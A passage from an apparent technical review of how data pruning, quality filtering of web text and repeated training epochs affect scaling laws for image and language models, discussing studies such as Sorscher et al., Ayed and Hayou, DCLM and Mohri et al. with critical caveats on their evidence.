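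It is also unclear how much compute the ImageNet runs saved. According to one appendix, all models in the scaling experiment trained for the same number of steps, so those with smaller kept sets repeated their data more often. According to another, the ImageNet experiments fixed the number of epochs, so smaller kept sets meant shorter runs. In a separate test with 20 per cent of ImageNet removed, extending training by roughly half of the steps that pruning had saved raised accuracy from 90.2 to about 90.5 per cent, and training beyond that did not reliably improve it.

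Pruning looked most effective for models that had already learned from other data. A network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet performed as well after *fine-tuning* (further training) on 10 per cent of CIFAR-10 as after fine-tuning on all of it. Pretraining on half of ImageNet could also prepare a network for CIFAR-10 as well as pretraining on the whole. Both results suggest that much of a model's data is unnecessary when the final task is easier than the one it trained on, though neither establishes an exponential law for pretraining.

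### How well pruning scores work

In the theory, the results of pruning depend on the score, so Sorscher and colleagues compared existing scores and two of their own on ImageNet. The table shows a selection. Accuracy is the share of test images for which the correct class was among the model's five best guesses. Training on the whole dataset gave an accuracy of 90.85 per cent.

| Score | Which examples count as hard | Accuracy with 80% kept | Accuracy with 60% kept |
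|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 89.88 | 88.21 |
| Memorisation | Those a model gets right only if it has trained on them | 90.66 | 89.03 |
| EL2N, one network | Those with large errors early in training | 90.31 | 88.48 |
| Ensemble active learning | Those about which a group of networks is uncertain | 90.31 | 89.36 |
| Forgetting | Those a model learns and then unlearns | 90.12 | 89.11 |
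| Diverse ensemble | Those that many of ten different models get wrong | 89.06 | 88.48 |
| Self-supervised prototypes | Those far from the nearest cluster of similar images | 90.47 | 88.55 |

Pruning with the best scores removed about 20 per cent of ImageNet without a clear loss of accuracy, which made each kept image as useful as 1.25 ordinary ones. Removing 20 per cent at random lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and the diverse-ensemble score did worse than that. With 40 per cent removed, even the best score lowered accuracy by about 1.5 points. Repeated runs of the same model typically stay within about half a point of their average, so the exact ranking of the scores is unreliable, but the benefit is clearly small.

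Sorscher and colleagues found that most pruning scores developed on small datasets did not work well on ImageNet. Other researchers had earlier used one such score, EL2N, which averages the size of a network's errors after a few epochs, to discard half of CIFAR-10 without losing accuracy. ImageNet may be unusually hard to prune, since its creators had already removed many uninformative pictures.

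Memorisation was among the strongest scores, but it takes a lot of computation because it requires comparing models trained with and without each example. The prototype score takes much less. A network trained on unlabelled images turns each image into a list of numbers, an algorithm groups these lists into clusters, and an image's difficulty is its distance from the nearest cluster centre. This score roughly matched memorisation as long as at least 70 to 80 per cent of the data was kept. Because it needs no labels, it is the most natural candidate for pruning large unlabelled collections.

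With all the scores, a strict ranking removed most pictures from some classes, because those classes consist mainly of easy pictures. To prevent this, Sorscher and colleagues kept at least half as many pictures in every class as they would have kept by pruning all classes equally. The results were worse without this correction, so the successful procedure did not rely on ranking alone.

### Pruning changes what the model learns from

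Losing whole classes is one case of a more general problem. Ayed and Hayou (2023), in *Data pruning and neural scaling laws*, argue that selecting examples by score changes the distribution of the training data, so the model may learn the wrong thing however large the pool is. They examine the gap between the test loss of a model trained on the kept examples and the lowest test loss that any setting of its parameters could achieve, as the pool grows without limit and the kept fraction stays fixed.

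A pruning method is *valid* at that fraction if the gap shrinks to zero. It is *consistent* if, for every setting of the parameters, the average loss on the kept set approaches the average loss on the original distribution. Consistency implies validity, and it also lets a developer compare models by their losses on the kept set. Random choice is consistent, by the law of large numbers.

With an unlimited pool of data, pruning by a score amounts to applying a fixed threshold, and every example on the wrong side disappears from training. Ayed and Hayou prove that, for yes-or-no classification, no score-based method is consistent for every model in a sufficiently flexible family. If the score depends on the labels, and some inputs could have either label, then for large enough models the method isn't even valid once the kept fraction is small enough. They also prove that for almost any score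 there is a dataset on which strict pruning fails, which can be constructed by placing most of the data where examples score as unimportant.

Pruning can fail in this way when labels are noisy. Suppose that 90 per cent of inputs of a certain kind have the label "yes", and that a good model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9. The GraNd score ranks examples by how strongly they would change the model, which in this simple case depends on the distance between the label and the predicted probability. The distance is 0.1 for a "yes" and 0.9 for a "no". If a developer keeps only the examples with high scores, the exceptions remain, and a model trained on them learns to answer "no". In a test with a simple classifier, keeping 20 per cent of the data this way reversed the usual labels on both sides of the boundary. A larger pool would not have helped, because it would only have supplied more exceptions.

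The perceptron theory avoids this because its teacher never gives a wrong label, so the correct solution still fits every example that pruning keeps. Ayed and Hayou also keep the model's size fixed while the data grows, and they say their theory does not cover models that grow with the data, which is the case Sorscher and colleagues analyse. The two sets of proofs are therefore compatible.

Ayed and Hayou overreach when they conclude that score-based pruning cannot improve scaling laws without modification. In one of their own experiments, where a small network learned a noise-free linear rule, pruning with GraNd beat the power law once there was enough data. When the rule was nonlinear or noisy, strict pruning did badly. This suggests the exponential result depends heavily on clean, simple labels.

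Their tests on photographs are less favourable to pruning. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, pruning by three common scores usually did worse than random choice when it kept about 30 per cent of the images or fewer. This matters because the exponential law requires strict pruning. Guo and colleagues (2022) had found the same weakness in an earlier benchmark. One of the three scores, DeepFool, came close to random choice when applied after the first epoch.

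Poor scoring may explain some of these failures. Ayed and Hayou scored the examples after one or five epochs of training, whereas Sorscher and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 probes for 20 epochs and averaged over ten of them. But Ayed and Hayou also tried scoring after ten epochs and found little difference from five.

### Mixing in random examples

Ayed and Hayou's remedy is to reserve part of the kept set for random examples from the rejected data, and to give these more weight in training. Suppose a developer keeps 20 per cent of the pool and chooses nine tenths of that by score. The high-scoring examples then make up 18 per cent of the pool, and the random ones make up 2 per cent but have to represent the other 82 per cent. Each random example therefore counts 41 times as much as a high-scoring one. Ayed and Hayou prove that this makes any score-based method consistent, as long as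 the random share is above zero.

Consistency guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data, so a consistent method may still do no better than random choice when data is limited. In the simple classifier, the corrected method generally needed between a third and half as much data as random choice to reach the same error. With only 10 per cent of the pool kept, however, random choice beat GraNd with or without the correction. This is probably because a few heavily weighted examples make training noisy, and the high-scoring examples add little when all of them are atypical. On photographs, the correction improved strict pruning. The corrected method sometimes beat random choice, but only with a well-chosen random share, and not always significantly. Ayed and Hayou leave open whether a corrected method can beat the power law.

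### When less data is better

The exponential law compares a pruned set with a random set of the same size. A developer who already has the whole pool may instead want to know whether discarding some of it would produce a better model than training on all of it. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat, 2025) gives a theory of when this happens, allowing for errors in both the labels and the pruning score.

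Dohmatob and colleagues use a set-up similar to the perceptron one. One set of weights defines the true labels, a second produces the labels in the training data, and a third scores the examples. The angle between the first two determines how many training labels are wrong, and the angle between the first and third determines how good the score is. The student is a linear classifier trained by least squares. They derived its exact test error in the limit where the numbers of examples and weights grow together. In simulations with 200 weights and 500 to 2,000 examples, the formula was within 5 per cent of the measured error in all 15 settings they tried.

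They proved that, with abundant data and a nearly perfect score, it is best to keep the hard examples when the labels are nearly perfect and the easy ones when the labels are poor. Labels are wrong mainly for inputs close to the decision boundary, which are the hard examples, so keeping those examples also keeps the wrong labels.

Calculations then compared the effect of keeping different fractions of the data, for small and large pools with good and poor labels. Discarding most of the data lowered the error only when the pool was large and the labels were good. In the other three cases, keeping all the data gave the lowest error.

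The theory also covers pruning that removes examples that are too easy and those whose labels differ from the scoring model's predictions. This is closer to how developers build small sets of worked mathematics problems, where they check the answers before choosing the difficult questions.

Dohmatob and colleagues tested whether it is better to keep easy or hard examples on ImageNet. They trained a network on part of the dataset, used it to label and score images, and trained a new network on the selected images. Keeping easy examples worked better when the first network had learned from 160,000 images. When it had learned from 1.2 million, keeping hard examples worked better, and the result was close to training on the true labels. The experiment fits the theory only loosely, because the theorem for poor labels assumes a nearly perfect score, while in the experiment the same weak network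 supplied both the labels and the scores.

### Language models

The language-model results in the paper come from other researchers' work on fine-tuning. LIMO and s1, two methods from 2025, train an existing model on a small number of difficult problems with detailed solutions. Dohmatob and colleagues list scores on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, for versions of a 32-billion-parameter model. The original model scored 16.5 per cent, a version fine-tuned on 59,000 examples scored 53.3 per cent, and a version fine-tuned on 1,000 examples selected from those 59,000 scored 56.7 per cent.

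The saving in data is impressive, but the improvement of 3.4 percentage points over the full pool is only one additional correct answer, because the 2024 AIME had 30 problems. These results support the claim that 1,000 well-chosen examples can be about as good as 59,000, but they are little evidence that the smaller set is better. The model had also already learned from a vast amount of text, so the small set may have taught it to use knowledge it already had.

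On the hardest AIME problems, more data helped. Accuracy rose from 28.4 per cent with 1,000 examples to 35.4 per cent with 2,000, 52.1 per cent with 10,000 and 64.9 per cent with a million. A different collection of 114,000 examples gave only 47.9 per cent, so the source of the examples matters as well as their number. Dohmatob and colleagues explain the contrast with ordinary problems by treating the model as a good source of labels for those problems and a poor one for the hardest. This is plausible as an analogy, but the results do not test the theory, because a stronger model wrote the solutions in these datasets, as the paper notes elsewhere.

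The results also don't show exponential improvement. If the error rate on the hardest problems had kept falling exponentially after the first two results, 28 per cent of answers would have been wrong at 10,000 examples and almost none at a million, but the actual figures were 48 and 35 per cent. These results aren't a fair test of the pruning law, though, because the larger sets were not stricter selections from growing pools.

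An exponential law would matter most in pretraining, but none of the three papers demonstrates exponential scaling in a large language model. The experiments by Sorscher and colleagues and by Ayed and Hayou used perceptrons, other simple classifiers and image networks, and Dohmatob and colleagues add only fine-tuning results for language. Sorscher and colleagues proposed pruning the huge unlabelled collections that large models are trained on, including the 780 billion tokens used for Google's PaLM, but did not try it.

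The result may change when the data is text. Many continuations of a sentence are possible, so the next token is a noisy label of the kind that made GraNd unreliable. A score based only on the model's error would keep passages that are hard to predict because they contain unfamiliar facts, but also those that are hard to predict because they contain random serial numbers or garbled tables. The floor in the Chinchilla formula would also remain, so at best the exponential could apply to the part of the loss above it.

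The student perceptron and a language model differ more fundamentally in what they have to learn. The perceptron has a fixed number of weights to determine, and each good example makes all of them more precise. In the heavy-tailed model of Zou and colleagues, a language model has to learn endlessly many separate patterns, and it can't learn a pattern without seeing it. Suppose pruning with a perfect score kept exactly one example of each of the K most common patterns. The remaining loss would be proportional to K^−(a−1), where a describes how quickly patterns become rarer. Since K is also the number of examples kept, the scaling exponent would be a − 1, compared with (a − 1)/a for random text. For a = 1.39, ideal pruning would raise the exponent from 0.28 to 0.39. Keeping ten times as many examples would then remove 59 per cent of the reducible loss instead of 48 per cent.

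That would be a large improvement, but it would still be a power law. Finding the K patterns would also take a pool proportional to K^a, so the exponent measured against the pool would stay at 0.28. A model could do better if it learned several patterns from one example, or if learning some patterns let it predict others.

The compute needed for scoring further limits pruning. At the 1.8 per cent kept share in the perceptron example, scoring the pool with a model as large as the one being trained would take about 18 times as much compute as the training itself. A much smaller scorer would probably be less accurate, which in the perceptron theory raises the share of the pool worth keeping. Sorscher and colleagues proposed sharing carefully pruned "foundation datasets", which would at least spread the scoring compute over many models.

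## Quality filtering and its dependence on compute

Developers of language models mostly select text with quality filters, which need little enough compute to run on the whole web, rather than by ranking examples by difficulty. The best-known open filters discard 87 to 98 per cent of the tokens in Common Crawl, and in published comparisons they produce clearly better models for the same compute. The advantage shrinks as training gets longer, because the filtered set is small and the model has to repeat it. In experiments on small samples of the web, large models trained for long enough did better on the unfiltered text than on any filtered version. It is uncertain whether the same will happen with the whole web, because the evidence is an extrapolation to about 10³⁰ FLOPs, some 2,000 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

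### From web pages to a training set

A filtering pipeline usually begins with simple rules. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) describes a pipeline that skips addresses on a blocklist of 4.6 million domains, mainly fraudulent or adult sites, and extracts the main text of each remaining page without menus and advertisements. A small classifier then identifies the language, and keeping only English leaves 48 per cent of the original documents. Further rules remove documents that repeat lines or phrases too often, have an unusual length or contain too many symbols, leaving 23 per cent. Finally, deduplication removes long identical passages, as well as near-copies of whole documents, which are found by comparing short numerical fingerprints. About 12 per cent of Common Crawl remains, according to *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023).

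Penedo and colleagues avoided learned quality classifiers because they did not want to introduce biases. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, added one. They assembled DCLM-Pool, 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text from before 2023, applied RefinedWeb's rules and deduplication, and scored the remaining documents with fastText, a simple classifier based on words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it to distinguish about 200,000 examples of good text from 200,000 random web documents. The good examples were mostly instructions with answers and popular explanations from a Reddit forum, as *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out, rather than encyclopaedia articles or books. They kept the top-scoring 10 per cent of documents as DCLM-Baseline, which has 3.8 trillion tokens.

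Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ran these filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from DCLM-Pool and measured how much text each kept.

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a classifier identifies as English | 28.2% | 189 million |
| Repetition | Documents without too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% | 304 million |
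| Stop words | Documents with at least two common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% | 338 million |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass all three of these and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that survive deduplication and the classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

The English filter alone removes 72 per cent of the tokens, and RefinedWeb as a whole removes 87 per cent. So most of what RefinedWeb discards is text in other languages, or in no recognisable language, rather than poor English. The full DCLM-Baseline is 1.6 per cent of DCLM-Pool, a slightly smaller share than in the sample, probably because a larger pool contains more duplicates.

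### Gains at present levels of compute

Li and colleagues judged each training set by a score averaged over 22 benchmark tasks, on which random guessing earns 0 and perfect answers earn 100. Models with 7 billion parameters trained on about 140 billion tokens scored 34.2 with C4, 36.9 with RefinedWeb and 44.1 with DCLM-Baseline. Switching from RefinedWeb to DCLM-Baseline gained 7.2 points, while doubling the compute by training on twice as many tokens of DCLM-Baseline gained another 4.8, for a score of 48.9. In a longer run of 2.6 trillion tokens, with some mathematics and code added, the model answered 64 per cent of MMLU questions correctly. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66 per cent with 6.6 times as much training compute.

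The choice of examples of good text mattered more than the strictness of the threshold. In a separate comparison of classifiers at the 7-billion-parameter scale, replacing the standard examples with Wikipedia articles lowered the score from 41.0 to 35.7, while keeping the top 20 per cent of documents instead of the top 10 lowered it to 38.7. More elaborate scoring methods did no better than fastText. With 1.4-billion-parameter models, fastText gave a score of 30.2, asking a language model whether each document was helpful gave 28.6, and RefinedWeb's rules alone gave 27.5.

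### What a quality classifier selects

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple, 2026) tested whether quality classifiers select web pages that resemble their good examples, as developers often assume. The team filtered a 32-trillion-token web collection with several classifiers, each trained on a different set of trusted documents, and trained models with 350 million parameters on the results. They always kept enough text to avoid repeating any during training. For most of the trusted sets, stricter filtering raised accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. But as filtering became stricter, the loss on the trusted documents fell at first and then rose. With two of the sets, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the trusted documents worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

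A classifier learns what distinguishes trusted documents from the web, not what is typical of those documents. An ideal classifier ranks a document by the ratio of its probability in the trusted set to its probability on the web. Suppose that long explanations make up 20 per cent of the trusted set and 10 per cent of the web, while quiz answers make up 2 per cent of the trusted set and 0.02 per cent of the web. The ratio is 2 for the explanations and 100 for the quiz answers, so a strict filter keeps the quiz answers and drops the explanations, even though explanations are ten times as common in the trusted set.

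Filtering web data with a quality classifier can still help on benchmarks. Nait Saada and colleagues divided one trusted set into tenths by classifier score and found that the top tenth was closest to the ARC-Easy questions. As they filtered the web more strictly, the loss on the top tenth kept falling, while the loss on the bottom tenth rose sharply. They also found that resampling the web to match a trusted set as a whole gave a lower loss on that set than classifier filtering did, but lower benchmark accuracy.

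They also report that filtered text can be better for training than the trusted set itself, giving 53.8 per cent accuracy compared with 50.1. No trusted set was large enough to train on, so they made one from the top 20 per cent of the web as ranked by a first classifier. The filtered text was the top 1 per cent as ranked by a second. The experiment therefore compares a strict filter with a looser one and is little evidence that filtered web pages are better than documents chosen by hand.

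Another experiment suggests that classifier scores reflect style and subject more than cleanliness. When Nait Saada and colleagues scrambled the words in some documents, models trained on less scrambled collections usually outperformed models trained on more scrambled ones, even when tested on the more scrambled collections. Training on text with high classifier scores brought no such general benefit. Developers who measure benchmark accuracy will therefore tend to prefer stricter filters than developers who measure loss on a broad range of text.

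### A scaling law for filtered image data

At each of the five scales in the benchmark built by Li and colleagues, the pool contains about 57 times as many tokens as the model trains on, so a filter can discard 98 per cent of the pool and still leave enough for a single pass. The largest developers don't have that much text to spare. A compute-optimal run of 41 trillion tokens, the size estimated earlier for Grok 4's compute, would have to go through DCLM-Baseline about 11 times.

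*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) studied this trade-off in CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions. The pool had 128 million image-caption pairs. One filter used an existing model to select the 10 per cent of pairs whose captions best matched their images. After training on 128 million samples, counting repeats, filtering had raised average accuracy on 18 tasks by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond about 450 million samples, training on the unfiltered pool gave the better model. By then, the filtered run had used each of its pairs about 35 times, compared with 3.5 times in the unfiltered run.

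Goyal and colleagues explain the reversal with a law in which both quality and repetition act on the exponent. The error after n samples is

y = a·n^b + d

where a is the coefficient, d is the floor and b is the exponent, written here as a negative number. On the kth pass through the same data, b shrinks to

b_k = b·(1/2)^((k−1)/τ)

so τ is a half-life, the number of extra passes that halves b. Goyal and colleagues sorted the pairs into buckets by a quality score and fitted b and τ to each bucket separately. The best tenth of the pool had a b of −0.18, and the fourth-best tenth had a b of −0.10. The worse buckets also had shorter half-lives, which Goyal and colleagues interpret as a sign of less variety.

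According to the fitted law, after four passes through the best bucket, another pass reduced the error less than fresh data from the fourth-best bucket. This implies a half-life, τ, of about four passes for the best bucket. With τ = 4, the exponent b falls to −0.09 by the fifth pass. That pass increases the number of samples by a quarter, so it multiplies the reducible error by 1.25^−0.09, a reduction of 2.0 per cent. The same number of fresh pairs would reduce the error by 3.9 per cent if they came from the best bucket and by 2.2 per cent if they came from the fourth-best.

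When a developer combines buckets, the law averages their exponents and lengthens their half-lives in proportion to the number of buckets, so Goyal and colleagues could predict the best threshold without first training on the combinations. They predicted that ImageNet accuracy would be highest when keeping 10 per cent of the pool for runs of up to 100 million samples, 20 per cent for runs of up to 350 million and 30 per cent for longer runs. Test runs on the combined buckets followed the same pattern. The best filter became looser as compute increased, but within this range it was never best to stop filtering altogether.

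The differing values of b are weak evidence that quality changes the exponent. Goyal and colleagues gave every bucket the same coefficient, so any difference in quality had to appear in b or in the half-life. Bansal and colleagues instead fitted their translation curves well with a common exponent and varying coefficients. Each image bucket held only 12.8 million pairs, so any run longer than that repeated data, which combined the effect of repetition with the effect of more training. Goyal and colleagues leave open whether the same constants would apply to a pool 100 times as large.

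### Training on the unfiltered pool

Mohri and colleagues removed the compute limit from the comparison by looking for the lowest loss that each dataset could yield with any model size and any amount of training. They drew random pools of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM-Pool and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters, often for many epochs. They lengthened the runs until the loss levelled off or they ran out of compute. They averaged the loss over three collections of fairly clean text (C4, educational web pages and model-written articles), which should, if anything, favour filtering.

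On the 670-million-token pool, the result depended on model size. With 15 million parameters, the unfiltered pool stayed behind the four looser filters in the table even after 100 billion tokens of training, or about 150 passes. With 330 million parameters or more, it eventually overtook all five filters, and did so sooner with larger models. A one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered pool reached the lowest loss, 3.37 nats. As compute increased, the unfiltered pool went from the worst of the six datasets to the best.

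The 14 million tokens left by DCLM-Baseline are too few to test that filter fairly, so Mohri and colleagues also tested it with 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had. Training on the unfiltered pool still gave a lower loss. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

Some of the benefit of the unfiltered pool may come from text in other languages, since the English filter accounts for most of what RefinedWeb removes. Facts and patterns learned from such text could also help a model with English. But the pool also beat the repetition-filtered data, and the repetition filter does not select by language, so text in other languages is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

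### Why junk text did little harm

To test how bad the extra text could be, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of artificial junk to the 670-million-token pool: random strings from an invented vocabulary of 10,000 words, and additional web documents with their words shuffled. The most extreme mixture had eight times as much shuffled text as intact text.

Both shuffled documents and random strings hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, however, every mixture with shuffled documents except the most extreme overtook the original pool after about 11 billion tokens of training. Random strings mostly did not help, but the gap between the mixtures containing them and the original pool narrowed as models grew.

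Shuffled documents still contain information, because words such as "France" and "Paris" appear together. After 11 billion tokens, a model trained on the original pool had seen each document about 16 times. The shuffled documents took the place of further repetitions, from which a model learns little. The experiment therefore supports adding bad text when good text has run out, but not while fresh good text is available.

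Mohri and colleagues also give a simple mathematical model of why size matters. The training data mixes several tasks, each with its own kind of input, and the model is a matrix of rank r, meaning that it can represent only r independent patterns. The lowest squared error it can reach is

(the sum of σⱼ² for all j > r) + noise

where σⱼ² is the strength of the jth strongest pattern in the data, taking account of how often it occurs. Suppose that there are three useful patterns with strengths of 4, 2 and 1, and one junk pattern with a strength of 3. On clean data, a model of rank 3 learns everything useful. On the mixture, it learns the junk and loses the weakest useful pattern. A model of rank 4 has room for all of them.

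This explains how junk could harm a small model and leave a large one unaffected, but not why junk would help. The formula assumes unlimited data, so it leaves out the scarcity that made the shuffled documents useful. It also assumes that the inputs of different tasks never overlap, so the model can always tell junk from good text. When that assumption fails, size does not help. For example, the models trained with shuffled documents lost their advantage in predicting the first word of a document, because nothing before that word indicates whether the text is shuffled.

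False statements in ordinary prose are more serious, since a model repeatedly trained on the claim that Copenhagen is the capital of France will probably learn it. Mohri and colleagues looked for such errors in Common Crawl by using a language model to judge documents related to MMLU questions in four subjects. On average, two to six of the documents found supported a question's correct answer, and fewer than 0.25 contradicted it. This is encouraging, but four subjects cover very little of what people get wrong on the web.

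### Extrapolating to the whole web

The larger the pool, the longer a model must train before the unfiltered text overtakes RefinedWeb. For models with one billion parameters, this took about one pass through the pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through a pool of 2 billion and ten passes through the pool of 10 billion. A pool 15 times larger therefore required about 150 times as much training, up from 0.7 billion to 100 billion tokens. Larger models needed fewer passes. For models with 80 million parameters, the unfiltered text overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but showed no sign of doing so on the largest.

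Mohri and colleagues extrapolated these results to the 240 trillion tokens of DCLM-Pool in two ways, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and the other assuming four passes through the pool. In each case, they fitted a power law between the size of the pool and the compute at which unfiltered text began to outperform filtered text. The data lay almost exactly on a straight line on logarithmic axes in both cases, and both fits put this threshold near 10³⁰ FLOPs for DCLM-Pool.

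The agreement between the two predictions offers limited reassurance, because they imply very different training runs and come from the same few crossing points, measured on at most five model sizes. By the rule C = 6ND, 10³⁰ FLOPs at 600 tokens per parameter would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters for 42 passes through the pool, while the same compute with four passes would train one with about 170 trillion parameters. The straightness of the fits is also unsurprising. Compute is proportional to model size times training tokens, and both generally rise with the pool, so even a rough relationship would produce a high correlation.

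The size of the extrapolation is a larger problem, because DCLM-Pool is 24,000 times the size of the largest pool in the experiments. Judging by the reported figures, the compute required grows roughly as the square of the pool's size. If the true exponent were 2.2 instead of 2.0, the estimate would be about 7.5 times higher, and if it were 1.8, about 7.5 times lower. An error of that size in the exponent would be easy to make with so few points, so the estimate is uncertain by about a factor of ten even if the power law continues to hold.

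It may not hold, for reasons that Mohri and colleagues mostly acknowledge. They tested only dense models, in which every parameter processes every token. Many large models instead use a *mixture of experts*, which activates only some of the parameters for each token and may be less stable on poor data. They did not change the order or weighting of the data during training, nor did they study post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Their text dates from before 2023, so it contains little AI-generated material, which is now more common on the web. Small random samples also contain far fewer duplicates than the whole of Common Crawl. Adding synthetic data to the filtered set might delay the crossing point by giving the developer more good text.

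The projection also compares the raw pool only with RefinedWeb. A filter designed for that much compute could, for example, keep foreign-language pages and remove only machine-generated spam, and nobody has shown that raw text would beat it. The experiments are stronger evidence for loosening filters as compute grows than for eventually abandoning them. Goyal and colleagues also found that filters for image data should become looser as compute grows.

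If training compute kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, it would reach 10³⁰ FLOPs around 2030. Mohri and colleagues cite a slower forecast, in which training runs reach 10²⁹ FLOPs by 2030. Their own projection favours filtering until then, and they expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

### Repeating good documents

For developers with today's budgets, a more pressing choice is whether to repeat a strictly filtered set or relax the filter. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) compared ten passes through the strictly filtered DCLM-Baseline with one pass through a version of the less filtered RefinedWeb ten times as large, using the same number of training tokens. Repeating DCLM-Baseline gave better benchmark scores at every budget tested. The largest models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on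 252 billion tokens, which takes about 1.9 × 10²² FLOPs.

The result depended on adjusting *weight decay*, a setting that discourages memorisation by shrinking the model's parameters slightly at each training step. With the usual setting, the largest model scored 48.9 after ten passes through DCLM-Baseline. Doubling the weight decay raised this to 52.3. Ten passes were still worse than a single pass through a dataset of the same quality and ten times the size, which gave a score of 55.0.

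These results are compatible with those of Mohri and colleagues, who let training continue far beyond one pass through the larger dataset. Fang and colleagues also expect that if data became much scarcer than compute, a few passes through RefinedWeb would beat many passes through DCLM-Baseline. Their use of benchmark scores probably also favoured the stricter filter, given what Nait Saada and colleagues found about quality classifiers. DCLM-Baseline tolerated repetition no better than the other datasets when measured by loss on C4.

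Loosening a filter can reduce quality less than one might expect. *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2024) combined several classifiers, relaxed the simple filtering rules and added model-written rewrites to build a set of 6.3 trillion tokens. In training runs of one trillion tokens with 8-billion-parameter models, the set matched DCLM-Baseline on MMLU, and it contained four times as many unique tokens of natural text. Because the set also includes rewrites, this result does not show how much the filter contributed.

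A developer can also repeat some documents more than others. DCLM-Baseline already does this by accident, because Li and colleagues deduplicated the crawl in separate pieces and so did not remove many copies that were in different pieces. Fang and colleagues found that duplicated text made up 33 per cent of a version built from a small part of the pool and 83 per cent of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. If the duplicates are of average length, the full 3.8 trillion tokens include only about 0.65 trillion tokens of distinct text.

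Fang and colleagues selected 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline in several ways and trained 7-billion-parameter models on each selection. Keeping duplicates together, so that the selection was as repetitive as the full dataset, gave a score of 34.1. Random sampling, which left few copies, gave 44.4. Removing all duplicates before sampling gave 41.7, less than random sampling alone, because widely copied documents tend to be better and are more likely to be sampled when their duplicates are left in. Choosing one copy of each of the best documents, judged by classifier score and number of copies, gave 46.1.

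That method works only when there are enough good documents to fill the training run. In a second test, Fang and colleagues chose the 138 billion tokens from a repetitive set of just 280 billion. The best rule gave documents with higher classifier scores more copies, up to five, and the resulting model scored 41.2. Using about three copies of every selected document gave 40.4, a difference small enough to be chance. Leaving the accidental duplicates as they were gave 34.1.

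## Repeating data over several epochs

Developers who run out of filtered text before they run out of compute can train on the same text again. The first few repeats are nearly as good as fresh text, but the benefit shrinks with every epoch, and eventually the model overfits and its held-out loss rises. The best-known formula for repeated data describes the shrinking benefit but not the overfitting, and it favours small models trained for many epochs. A newer formula adds a penalty for overfitting and favours larger models trained for fewer epochs. Following the newer formula has given lower losses in direct tests, though only with models far smaller than frontier models.

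### Effective data

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues convert repeated text into effective data. Suppose that each pass through a token is worth a fixed fraction, 1 − δ, of the pass before. With U unique tokens and R extra epochs after the first, the effective data is

D_eff = U + (1 − δ)U + (1 − δ)²U + … + (1 − δ)^R·U

Adding up the series gives U + U·R*·(1 − (1 − δ)^R), where R* stands for (1 − δ)/δ. When δ is small, 1 − δ is close to e^(−1/R*), so

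D_eff = U(1 + R*(1 − e^(−R/R*)))

This quantity replaces D in the Chinchilla formula. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated R* at 15.4 from 182 training runs, using models with 7 million to 9 billion parameters and up to 500 epochs. At that value, each pass is worth about 94 per cent of the one before. The table applies the formula to a corpus of 10 billion unique tokens, using their constants for C4.

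| Epochs | Effective data, in multiples of the corpus | Average value of a token | Data term (nats) | Data term with as many fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% | 0.443 | 0.443 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% | 0.279 | 0.272 |
| 16 | 10.6 | 66% | 0.193 | 0.167 |
| 64 | 16.1 | 25% | 0.166 | 0.102 |
| No limit | 16.4 | – | 0.165 | 0 |

However long training continues, the corpus never counts as more than 16.4 times its size in fresh tokens. In the earlier example of a 41-trillion-token run, the 11 passes through DCLM-Baseline would count as 31 trillion fresh tokens. If duplicates leave only 0.65 trillion distinct tokens in that set, it can count as at most about 11 trillion, however many times it is repeated.

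Measurements confirm that repeating data for four epochs does little harm. An 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens for four epochs had a held-out loss only 0.5 per cent higher than one trained on 178 billion fresh tokens. In a separate test of 4.2-billion-parameter models, scores on 19 language tasks did not differ significantly between repeated and fresh data for up to about four epochs. Replacing up to half of the text with Python code did not lower these scores either, so code can also supplement a small text corpus.

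### Loss that rises again

In this formula, effective data never falls as R increases, so an extra epoch never raises the predicted loss. Real models can get worse with more epochs because they start to memorise the training text instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. In Muennighoff and colleagues' experiments with 100 million unique tokens, the loss of several models had risen by the 200th epoch and then fell again with further training.

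They left most such runs out of the fit. They argued that a developer can avoid the problem by stopping earlier or choosing a smaller model, and that better regularisation (techniques that discourage memorising) might prevent it altogether. They also tried a formula in which the exponents shrink with repetition. This formula allows the loss to rise, but it greatly overestimated how long repetition stays useful.

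Overfitting also occurs in less extreme cases. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 epochs, without weight decay. About a quarter of the repeated runs that could be compared with a single-epoch run on the same text finished with a higher loss than the single-epoch run, a result that no value of R* could reproduce.

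### A penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens in full and add a separate cost for overfitting. In its simplest form, their law is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of extra epochs and with the number of parameters per unique token, since a larger model can memorise more of the text.

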